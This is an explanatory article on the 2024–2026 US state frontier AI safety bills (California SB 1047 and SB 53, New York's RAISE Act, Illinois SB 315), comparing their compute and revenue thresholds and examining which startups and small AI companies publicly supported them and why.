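# Startup founders and small AI companies that supported frontier AI safety bills

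## What the bills required and which companies they covered

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in several US states wrote bills for companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Some versions would have required these companies to guard against catastrophic accidents and misuse, while others only required them to disclose how they do so. Venture capital firms and trade associations opposed many of the bills in the name of startups, but some startup founders and small AI companies publicly backed them. Four bills are central to this dispute. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026.

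All four bills concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators mostly relied on a proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model. All four bills set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step.

Whether a founder risked anything by supporting one of these bills depends first on whether the bill could ever apply to the founder's own company. A few numerical thresholds determined which companies were covered, and those thresholds changed.

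### SB 1047 and its versions

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 dates from 7 February 2024, according to the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The text that both chambers passed at the end of August, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was the most demanding of the four bills. It applied to "covered models", which were those that met its size and cost thresholds. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, build the capability to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer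 could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

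For as long as the model stayed in use, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the state Attorney General a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's enforcement clause. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

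In addition to developers, SB 1047 covered operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. These operators had to check the identity and purpose of customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, so few small firms are likely to own one.

The range of companies subject to these duties changed a great deal over the spring and summer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the version dated 20 March, describes a test with no dollar threshold. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, or if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform similarly to such a model on common benchmarks. A small laboratory that matched a 10^26 FLOP model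 would therefore have been covered however little it spent. It would also have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, whether it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities in the model, and to adopt a set of safeguards if it could not.

By June, a spending test had replaced the capability test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, describes covered models as those that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing at market prices to train. The committee concluded that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". That was plainly right for most startups, which would never spend $100 million on one training run, but it is less convincing for the few heavily funded ones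 that might.

The June text also covered models made by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model to adapt it to a task. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP became a developer with the full set of duties, regardless of how much they spent. This mattered to smaller firms because falling computing prices would have let companies with smaller budgets reach that threshold. The August text added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the computing thresholds, but the two dollar figures would have stayed in the statute, rising only with inflation.

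LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a log of the bill's drafts, lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone. A position letter, in which an organisation tells a legislature that it supports or opposes a bill, therefore means little without its date. In early April 2024, the bill had a capability test, no spending floor and a certificate under penalty of perjury. By the last week of August, it exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. Newsom vetoed that last version, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

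### Three laws on one pattern

SB 53 replaced most of these requirements with disclosure rules. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The signed text, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), contains no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing a risky model. It sorts companies into two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

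Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

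Other duties bind every frontier developer whatever its revenue:

- It must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, giving such things as the release date, the languages supported, the intended uses and a way to contact the company.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
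- It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
- It may not silence or punish employees who work on safety incidents for reporting serious dangers, and it must tell them of their rights.

SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. It can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can recover it. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing that penalty. Its employees could still go to court over retaliation, since the whistleblower section covers both large and smaller frontier developers.

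SB 53's treatment of small developers also changed in its last months. In early July 2025, the bill's coverage depended only on the computing power used to train a model. The Assembly privacy committee's *CalCompute* (2025) explains that, for a hearing on 16 July, the committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A startup that trained a model with 10^26 operations but earned less than $100 million would have been entirely exempt. According to the committee's September analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), legislators later raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, removed an audit requirement due to begin in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but required developers below the revenue threshold to publish a lighter report. The final law therefore requires less of a mid-sized company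 than the July amendments did, and slightly more of a very small one with a very large model.

As passed by New York's legislature in June 2025, the RAISE Act applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Its main definition of a frontier model required both 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute. Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). She had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*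 (2026). The final version uses California's test for which companies are covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its two tiers match California's almost word for word. In New York, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must also pay for the office in proportionate shares and file a statement with it of who owns them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers.

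Illinois brought back the audit requirement, and its act is the first of the three state laws to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They date Pritzker's signature to 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates it to 7 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits required from 1 January 2028. The Attorney General enforces it, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions and thresholds closely copy those in the two earlier laws. In the version that the Illinois Senate passed in May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers, but the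 72-hour incident reporting requirement applies to all frontier developers.

Side by side, the tests for coverage run as follows.

| Text | Training compute | Training cost | Fine-tuning | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar benchmark performance | No test | No separate test | No test |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No test |
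| SB 1047, passed August 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | No test |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP | No test | Counts towards the 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, as amended 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP | No test | Counts towards the 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP | No test | Counts towards the 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties |

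### How a bill reaches a small company

A law can affect a company directly, by putting a duty on it, or indirectly, by putting a duty on someone else, such as a supplier, in a way that changes the price, contract terms, quality, or availability of what the company buys. Most of the argument about startups concerns indirect effects, because the thresholds leave so few startups with duties of their own. The effects differ among four kinds of small company.

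These bills place direct developer duties on only one kind of AI startup, the would-be frontier developer, which has few employees and modest sales but trains, or hopes to train, at the scale of the largest laboratories. Suppose a startup raises $400 million from investors, spends $150 million of it on one training run that passes 10^26 FLOP, and sells $20 million of services a year. Under the August 2024 text of SB 1047, or the RAISE Act as legislators first passed it, the startup would have every duty. Under the three laws now on the books, it has only the lighter set, because money from investors is not revenue. The revenue of affiliates does count, so a laboratory controlled by a big technology company does not qualify for the lighter set. The findings in SB 53 also state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

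A downstream developer builds products on models that someone else trained, and most AI startups that sell software do this at least in part. None of the three signed laws imposes duties on them for doing so. SB 1047 would have affected them indirectly. The March 2024 draft would have required model developers that could not certify a model as safe to place "reasonable requirements" on anyone building derivative models from it, so a startup could have faced new requirements through its supplier's licence. The August text would have voided any contract term that shifted the model developer's liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access. Model developers could still have charged more or declined to release a model, and supporters and opponents disagreed over how likely that was.

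Companies that sell testing or auditing stand to gain customers, though how many depends on the bill. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026. SB 53, as signed, only requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. When the Assembly privacy committee proposed adding audits to SB 53, it chose a 2030 start to give a "nascent industry" time to grow. Illinois requires audits from 2028. SB 1047 would also have exposed auditors to penalties of up to $10 million in aggregate for related violations. The Illinois Senate's text forbids an audit where either party has a financial interest in the other, so a testing startup that had taken investment from a frontier laboratory could not audit that laboratory.

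Other companies have no direct stake. They train no models near the thresholds, do not depend on frontier models for their products, and sell no safety services. Their support is hard to explain by commercial interest, but they would also have no compliance costs. These categories can overlap. A startup may build on another firm's model today and plan to train its own next year, and that plan may influence its view of a bill more than its current product does.

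### A 30-person startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model

A company with 30 employees might download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public so that others can run and change them, and spend $2 million of computing on fine-tuning it for medical billing. None of the coverage tests counts employees. Coverage depends on the size of the original model and how much computing the $2 million buys. If training the original model took well under 10^26 FLOP and it performed accordingly, the startup is outside all of these texts. Coverage is harder to determine if the original model is above that threshold.

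The final version of SB 1047 paired two thresholds for fine-tuning, $10 million and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At that ratio, $2 million corresponds to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a fifth of the fine-tuning compute threshold and 6% of 10^26 FLOP. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the thresholds are not market prices.

The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 might have covered the startup, because a fine-tuned copy of a top model would probably score about as well as the original on common benchmarks, and the draft set no minimum spending for coverage. The June draft would not have covered it, but only because $2 million would not buy 3 × 10^25 FLOP of computing. If computing became five times cheaper, the startup would be covered. The August text would not cover it whatever computing costs, because $2 million is below the $10 million minimum.

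SB 53 counts the computing power used for both the original training run and later fine-tuning when it defines a frontier model, so the startup's version of a 10^26 model may itself be a frontier model. The startup is still not a frontier developer, because that definition counts the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the startup used 6% of the threshold. It therefore does not have to produce a transparency report or incident reports. The RAISE Act has the same wording and gives the same result.

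The Illinois Senate's version defines a frontier developer a little more loosely, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It omits California's clause about how much computing power that person has used. The natural reading still excludes the startup, because its own training falls far short of those specifications. If a court disagreed, the company would have to provide the short report and incident notices and meet the other basic duties, but it would not need an audit, because its revenue is far below $500 million.

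A budget of $12 million would change the result only under SB 1047. At the same price per FLOP, it buys 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds both fine-tuning thresholds in the bill's August text. If the base model was itself covered, a 30-person company would then have needed the full protocol, the yearly audit and the signed statement to the Attorney General. It would still have no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

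## The small companies on the first official support list for SB 1047

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the first hearing of SB 1047, on 2 April 2024, ends with a list of organisations that had taken a position on the bill. Apart from the three sponsors, it lists 38 supporters, about 18 of which appear to have been operating companies. The nine opponents were all business or trade associations. The committee described the supporters as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", although only one was a labour organisation. In June, an Assembly committee described a nearly identical list of supporters as "a variety of advocacy groups". Each description fits part of the list, and which fits better depends on who the companies were and how they came to be listed.

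### How a name gets onto the list

An organisation usually gets onto a support list by writing to the committee, because most supporters can say very little at a hearing. In the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), the chair, Thomas Umberg, allows each side two main witnesses, with two minutes each. Other people may give only their name, affiliation and position, and may send a letter if they have more to say. The Assembly's judiciary committee had almost the same rules on 2 July, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). *California Senate Bill 1047*, a page on the legislative tracking site BillSponsor, dates the Senate analysis to 29 March, four days before the Senate hearing, so the names in the analysis cannot have come from statements made there.

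Many of the companies may not have written their own letters. The California Assembly privacy committee's June analysis quotes a joint letter from "a coalition of labs, startups, and other entities including The Future Society", a policy nonprofit. The analysis does not name the other signatories, but the description matches much of the list. If most of the companies signed that letter, their founders agreed to a text someone else had drafted, which takes far less effort than preparing testimony.

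The bill's opponents worked in the same way. SIIA (2024), the Software and Information Industry Association, published a letter dated 8 May from several "undersigned organizations". One long phrase in its description of the bill also appears word for word in an article that CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, published on 3 April. So on either side, a few people could produce a long list of names.

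The heading of the May letter gives the version of the bill that the signatories opposed, the one amended on 30 April. The committee lists don't give a version. Wiener amended the bill on 20 March, nine days before the Senate committee finished its analysis, so a company that wrote in early March was supporting the February text.

The list also gives each supporter one line, whether it is a union body like the Iron Workers' district council or a company like Enh Alpha LLC. It doesn't show how many people a company employed, whether its staff agreed, or whether anyone there did more than agree to be listed. The names are not fully reliable either, since one sponsor appears as "Economic Security California Action" in the body of the analysis and "Economic Security Project Action" in the list.

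### Who the 38 supporters were

The table sorts the April supporters by type and gives the number of each type on the June list, including three organisations that had joined since April. It leaves out the sponsors.

| Type | April | June | Names on the April list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating companies | 18 | 17 | AE Studio, Causative Labs, Denizen, Depict.ai, Elicit, Enh Alpha LLC, Fathom Radiant, General Agents, General Proximity, Gladstone AI, Imbue, Loveable Labs, Momentum, New Media Studio, Normative, Panoplia Laboratories, Paper Farms, White Space Marketing Group |
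| Investors | 3 | 3 | Higher Ground Labs, Lionheart Ventures, Mythos Ventures |
| Nonprofits, mostly in AI safety research, training or policy | 13 | 10 | Apart Research, Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, Civic AI Security Program, FAR AI, Foresight Institute, ForHumanity, Future of Life Institute, Kira Center, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, Nonlinear, Redwood Research, Safe AI Future, The Future Society |
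| Student groups | 2 | 2 | AI Safety Student Team (Harvard), MIT AI Alignment |
| Others | 2 | 4 | District Council of Iron Workers, Indivisible CA StateStrong |

Some of these classifications are guesses. Denizen and Panoplia Laboratories might belong with the nonprofits, and names like Momentum and Causative Labs do not show what the organizations make. The count of 18 companies is therefore closer to a maximum than an exact count.

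About eight of the 18 clearly worked in AI. AE Studio, a software consultancy in Los Angeles, was one of the larger ones, with roughly 150 staff. It built software for clients and spent some of its profits on alignment research, which studies how to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. Gladstone AI had about four people and briefed US government officials on AI risk. Elicit sold a research assistant that searches and summarises scientific papers. Its chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, also welcomed SB 53 a year later, in a press release from the California State Senate.

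Fathom Radiant was designing optical hardware for AI computing, and General Agents was building software that operates a computer for the user. Imbue trained its own models. Depict.ai, which had gone through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, made product recommendation software for online shops. "Loveable Labs Incorporated" is almost certainly the Swedish company Lovable, then only months old, whose product writes web applications from plain-language instructions. Anton Osika co-founded both Lovable and Depict.ai, two of the eight companies.

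Several of the others were not really AI companies. General Proximity worked on drug discovery, White Space Marketing Group evidently did marketing, and Normative was probably the Stockholm company that sells carbon accounting software. They could still have a view on the bill, as users of AI or because their founders cared about the subject, but their support is weak evidence of what AI startups thought.

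Of the three investors, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures were small funds with a declared interest in the safe development of AI, and Higher Ground Labs backed campaign technology for progressive politics. Their support shows that not all startup investors opposed the bill. But the support of three small funds doesn't outweigh the opposition of the National Venture Capital Association, which wrote against the bill in August on behalf of the country's venture investors "and the entrepreneurs they support" (NVCA, 2024).

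According to the same letter, more than 4,200 AI startups based in California had raised money since 2020. Even if all 18 companies had been Californian AI startups, which they were not, they would have made up less than 0.5% of that number. The April list includes no startups on the opposing side, so it is an equally poor guide to how many startups disliked the bill.

### What the bill would have asked of them, and offered them

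In April 2024 SB 1047 would have covered none of these companies, and probably no released model from any company. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that sponsored the bill, told the Senate committee that models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "do not yet publicly exist". In June the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had been trained with roughly a tenth of that amount. Whether the bill would cover a company therefore depended on what it planned to train. In its own letter of support, Imbue called itself one of the few companies that might someday train a covered model. AE Studio, Elicit and Depict.ai would each have had to become a different kind of business to do so.

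Elicit and Lovable built on models that larger companies had trained, so the March draft could still have affected them through their suppliers' terms. Fathom Radiant's hardware was meant for large AI computers, so the bill's requirement that cluster operators run identity checks would have applied to its customers, or to Fathom Radiant itself if it ever ran a large enough cluster.

The bill also contained two provisions that small AI companies might have wanted even if they had no interest in catastrophic risk. One was a pricing rule that would have required anyone selling access to a covered model or a large computing cluster to publish a uniform price schedule and avoid unlawful discrimination between customers. Economic Security California Action argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, which put startups without ties to them at a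 disadvantage. Wiener said he included the rule to give smaller developers the same opportunities as large ones.

The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised this part of it. But the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, warned that if the state paid for the cluster with private donations, the money would probably come from the large technology companies that the bill was meant to regulate. Founders could not be sure of getting these benefits. In the summary of the final bill on BillSponsor's page, CalCompute depends on a later budget appropriation, and the pricing rule does not appear.

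The opponents' main argument about competition was that the bill would protect the companies that already led the field. Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee that the bill treated derivatives of existing large models more leniently than new models trained from scratch, which it expected to discourage new entrants. The argument had some force against the March draft, which could cover a cheap new model if it performed well enough. It applies far more to Imbue than to Elicit or Lovable, which gained from having more models to choose between but were not trying to train a rival to the largest ones.

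Wiener answered that "the vast majority of AI startups" would have no new duties. That was a fair description of the companies on his list, but it limits what their support can prove, because most of them were backing obligations that would apply to others.

### Ties to the AI safety community

Critics of the bill noticed early on that many of its supporters knew each other. Fortune (2024) reported that when someone posted a list of supporting organisations with links to effective altruism, Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and parts of it treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority. Some of the organisations on the list had received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Fortune also reported that Open Philanthropy,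 a grantmaker with close ties to the movement, funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill.

On the facts, Tan had a point. Thirteen of the 38 supporters were nonprofits, nearly all focused on AI safety, and two more were student groups in the same field. Tallinn is also a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Several companies had similar connections. Elicit grew out of Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research with grants from Open Philanthropy. AE Studio had its own alignment researchers. Kristian Rönn, who ran the Stockholm company Normative, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. The founders were so close to one another that a joint letter could have circulated only among people who were already sympathetic.

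A more serious version of the complaint is that some supporters hoped to sell the testing the bill called for. The clearest case involved a sponsor rather than a listed company. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, was also a co-founder of Gray Swan AI, a startup that tests and secures AI models. When critics called this a conflict of interest in July 2024, he said he would give up his shares. Among the listed supporters, Gladstone AI came closest to selling safety expertise, and ForHumanity, a nonprofit, wrote criteria for auditing AI systems.

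The timing of the audit requirement weakens this complaint. In the March draft, developers without a safety certificate had to conduct audits only "as appropriate", and a new state office would have accredited outside firms for those who chose to use them. The Assembly committee proposed mandatory outside audits in June, to start in 2028, and the August text moved the date up to 2026. When these companies first signed, the bill did not require developers to hire outside auditors. A testing firm might have expected that requirement to come, and the March draft did call for a good deal of testing that developers could have hired outside firms to do. But these benefits were more speculative than the one critics had in mind by the end of the summer.

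Gladstone AI also seems to have supported the bill out of conviction rather than commercial calculation. Its March 2024 report, commissioned by the US State Department, recommended requiring developers to get government permission to train sufficiently powerful models. SB 1047 had no licensing system, as the Assembly committee pointed out in reply to rumours that it did. Gladstone was therefore supporting a weaker measure than it had already publicly recommended.

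Expertise and financial interest often occur together here because people who believe that advanced AI could cause mass casualties are more likely than others both to found a safety company and to sign a letter for a safety bill. The belief can explain both choices, even for a company that would earn nothing from the law. It seems to explain the support of a drug discovery company or a marketing firm better than any business motive does. On a technical question, such as whether developers can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, people who do that work are worth listening to even if they hope to be paid for it.

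This answers the accusation of self-dealing for most of the list, but it doesn't support the claim that these companies represented startups. A founder who joined through friends in AI safety may be sincere and well informed and still have very little in common with the typical founder of an AI sales tool. The stronger the case that shared beliefs brought the signatories together, the less we can infer from the list about founders who did not share them.

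### The Assembly lists and the first startup opposition

By the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June, the bill had gained a spending threshold of $100 million, and its list of official supporters had hardly changed. The California Legislature's analysis lists 36 supporters besides the sponsors. The Service Employees International Union's California council, Chapman University and the Latino Community Foundation had joined. Imbue, the Iron Workers, the Future of Life Institute, the Foresight Institute and ForHumanity were no longer listed.

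At least two of the supporters missing from the June list, Imbue and the Iron Workers, had not withdrawn, since both still supported the bill in September. They may have been missing because of paperwork, such as a letter that nobody sent again to the new committee. The 17 companies that stayed on the list may also have done nothing new, so their presence is not evidence that they had read the June amendments, which made audits compulsory and removed the exemption for models that a developer could vouch for as safe.

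The number of listed opponents had grown from nine to 19, and another two groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. The new opponents included organisations that represent small firms, such as the National Federation of Independent Business and the Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses. Others, such as the California Land Title Association, the Flasher Barricade Association and an insurance services company, had no obvious connection with AI and were as unexpected as the marketing firm among the supporters.

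The official opponents still included no AI startup or venture capital firm, though the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, said that it remained concerned about "the impact on startups". Wiener told the committee at the hearing that the bill was meant first of all to support competition and innovation, according to the CalMatters transcript.

Founders began to oppose the bill publicly in the second half of June, when Y Combinator circulated a letter for them to sign. By 1 July Wiener was writing to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to answer their criticisms. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes his reply that the bill wrote into law safety measures AI companies had already promised. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) responded on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment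 and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for the industry. The venture capital association's letter followed on 6 August, a day before the bill came up in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

Groups that speak for startups also signed a request for a veto on 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) names Engine, an advocacy organisation for startups, among the signatories. In September the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) listed "AI startups, small businesses" first among those the bill would hurt. CCIA had been one of the nine opponents in April, none of which was a startup.

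Votes against the bill became more common over the same months. BillSponsor lists no votes against it in the Senate Judiciary Committee in April or the Assembly privacy committee in June, and only one on the Senate floor in May. One member of the Assembly Judiciary Committee voted no in July, as did three members of the Appropriations Committee in August. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and nine senators voted against it when it returned to the Senate. Members of Congress and business groups were also campaigning against the bill by then, so the founders' letters can't account for all of the change. Wiener had narrowed the bill more than once, so stricter terms probably don't explain the lost votes.

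## Imbue, Magic and xAI, newer developers that backed SB 1047

Most of the companies that supported SB 1047 would have had to change their business before the bill could apply to them, but Imbue, Magic and xAI already trained their own language models and hoped to train larger ones. All three were young in 2024, though not all were small, and some were much closer than others to the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company risks little by backing rules it doesn't expect to have to follow, so support from those closer to the threshold is more informative.

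### What each of them said

Imbue, a San Francisco company that Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht founded to build AI agents, was on SB 1047's official support list from the first hearing. *Support for SB 1047*, a page on the campaign's website, quotes from Imbue's letter. The company thought the bill struck an appropriate balance between innovation and risk. It described itself as "one of the few companies that may in the future develop models" covered by the bill, and as "proof that all frontier model developers can implement robust safety practices while remaining competitive".

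One company's experience can't prove that, and Imbue's was limited. It had not trained a model near the threshold, so it never had to meet the bill's most expensive requirements. The podcast Latent Space described Imbue's largest model as internal, which suggests that the company had not had to decide whether such a model was safe to release either.

From June 2024, the smallest model SB 1047 covered would have cost $100 million in computing. If testing, audits and paperwork cost its developer $3 million a year, that would be 3% of the computing cost. Staff time could be a bigger problem. Imbue's *Training a 70B model from scratch* (2024) reported that about a dozen engineers and researchers had done the work, so moving three of them to compliance would have taken about a quarter of the team.

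Magic, which was developing models to write software, left much less of a record. After the veto, the bill's sponsors listed Magic, Imbue and Notion among the startups that had supported it, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They did not quote Magic, which seems never to have published a letter or statement on the bill. Magic is on neither the April nor the June committee list, so it may have backed the bill later, when the terms were easier for small developers. Its reasons are unknown. In a safety policy published in July 2024, the closest thing to a statement of its views, Magic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities once they scored above 50% on a coding benchmark. SB 1047 would have required something similar of covered developers, but the policy does not endorse the bill.

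Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, endorsed the bill on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly passed it. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes his post, in which he wrote that this was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that he thought California "should probably pass" the bill. He added that he had argued for more than 20 years that AI should be regulated like any other product that might endanger the public.

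Musk posted his support under his own name, and xAI does not appear to have sent a letter of its own. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, among the people from AI companies who signed a statement also supporting the bill. The signatories called it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier developers to test whether their models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place. Keele's signature is useful evidence because a head of legal would normally be closely involved in complying with such a law.

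Musk's endorsement, like Anthropic's view that the bill was good on balance, is evidence of what a well-funded developer could accept, but it reveals little about small firms. xAI was little more than a year old, but it had raised $6 billion in May 2024 at a valuation of about $24 billion. Musk could also recruit from Tesla and use data from X, his social network. Compliance costs that might worry a company of 20 or 30 people would hardly have mattered to xAI, and Musk depended less than most founders on the goodwill of the venture capital firms that opposed the bill.

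### How far each company was from the threshold

There is a standard way to estimate how much computing went into a language model. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. Two of the six come from running the model forward to make a prediction, and about four from working backward to adjust the parameters. So:

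training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Imbue reported that its largest model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. That gives a training compute of 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/120 of 10^26.

Imbue also trained many smaller models to find the best settings for the large one. SB 1047 counted computing model by model, so these would not have counted toward the threshold. Imbue's *Open-sourcing CARBS* describes two sets of experiments, more than 1,800 in all, on models with between 300 million and 3 billion parameters. If every one had been a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a generous assumption, they would have added about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Even with these included, Imbue's total would have been about one thirty-fifth of the threshold.

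The same formula can't be used for Magic or xAI, because Magic did not publish the size of its models or the amount of training text, and xAI published the parameters of its first model, Grok-1, but not the number of training tokens. Another way to compare the three companies is by how long the chips each reported having in 2024 would have needed to perform 10^26 operations. The estimates below assume that an Nvidia H100, the standard AI training chip at the time, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second and reaches 40% of that in practice.

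| Company | H100 chips reported in 2024 | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Money raised by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbue | About 4,000 | About two years | About $220 million |
| Magic | About 8,000 | About one year | About $465 million |
| xAI | About 100,000 | About one month | More than $6 billion |

On the same assumptions, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, it would have cost $140 million to $210 million in 2024, so a model that exceeded the computing threshold would probably have exceeded the $100 million cost threshold too. One such run would have cost most of the money Imbue had raised, between a third and a half of what Magic had raised, and 2% or 3% of what xAI had raised.

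In spring 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill described the threshold as "out of reach for all but a handful of entities". Imbue described itself as one of the few companies that might cross it, which was therefore ambitious but not absurd for a company that already trained large models from scratch. Magic was closer to the threshold and resembled the kind of startup most exposed to a cost test, one with a lot of investors' money and almost no sales. It had 23 employees when it announced its last funding round, the day after the Assembly vote.

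xAI crossed the threshold soon afterwards. It released Grok 3 in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that training it had taken several times 10^26 FLOP. Had Newsom signed SB 1047, xAI would probably have had a covered model within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2025.

### Was the support cheap?

A company might have backed the bill because it feared what the technology could do, because it wanted a reputation as a responsible developer without giving up anything significant, or because it expected the bill to hurt its competitors more than itself. It could have had more than one of these motives, and a letter can't show which mattered most, but each would lead to different behaviour.

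The charge of cheap signalling depends on how likely the law is to apply to a company and how much it would hurt the company if it did. If Imbue had put its chance of training a covered model within three years at 10%, and compliance would then have cost $3 million a year, its expected cost would have been $300,000 a year. That is a modest price for goodwill among legislators and researchers who cared about safety. Musk was almost certain to be covered, but he could easily afford to comply.

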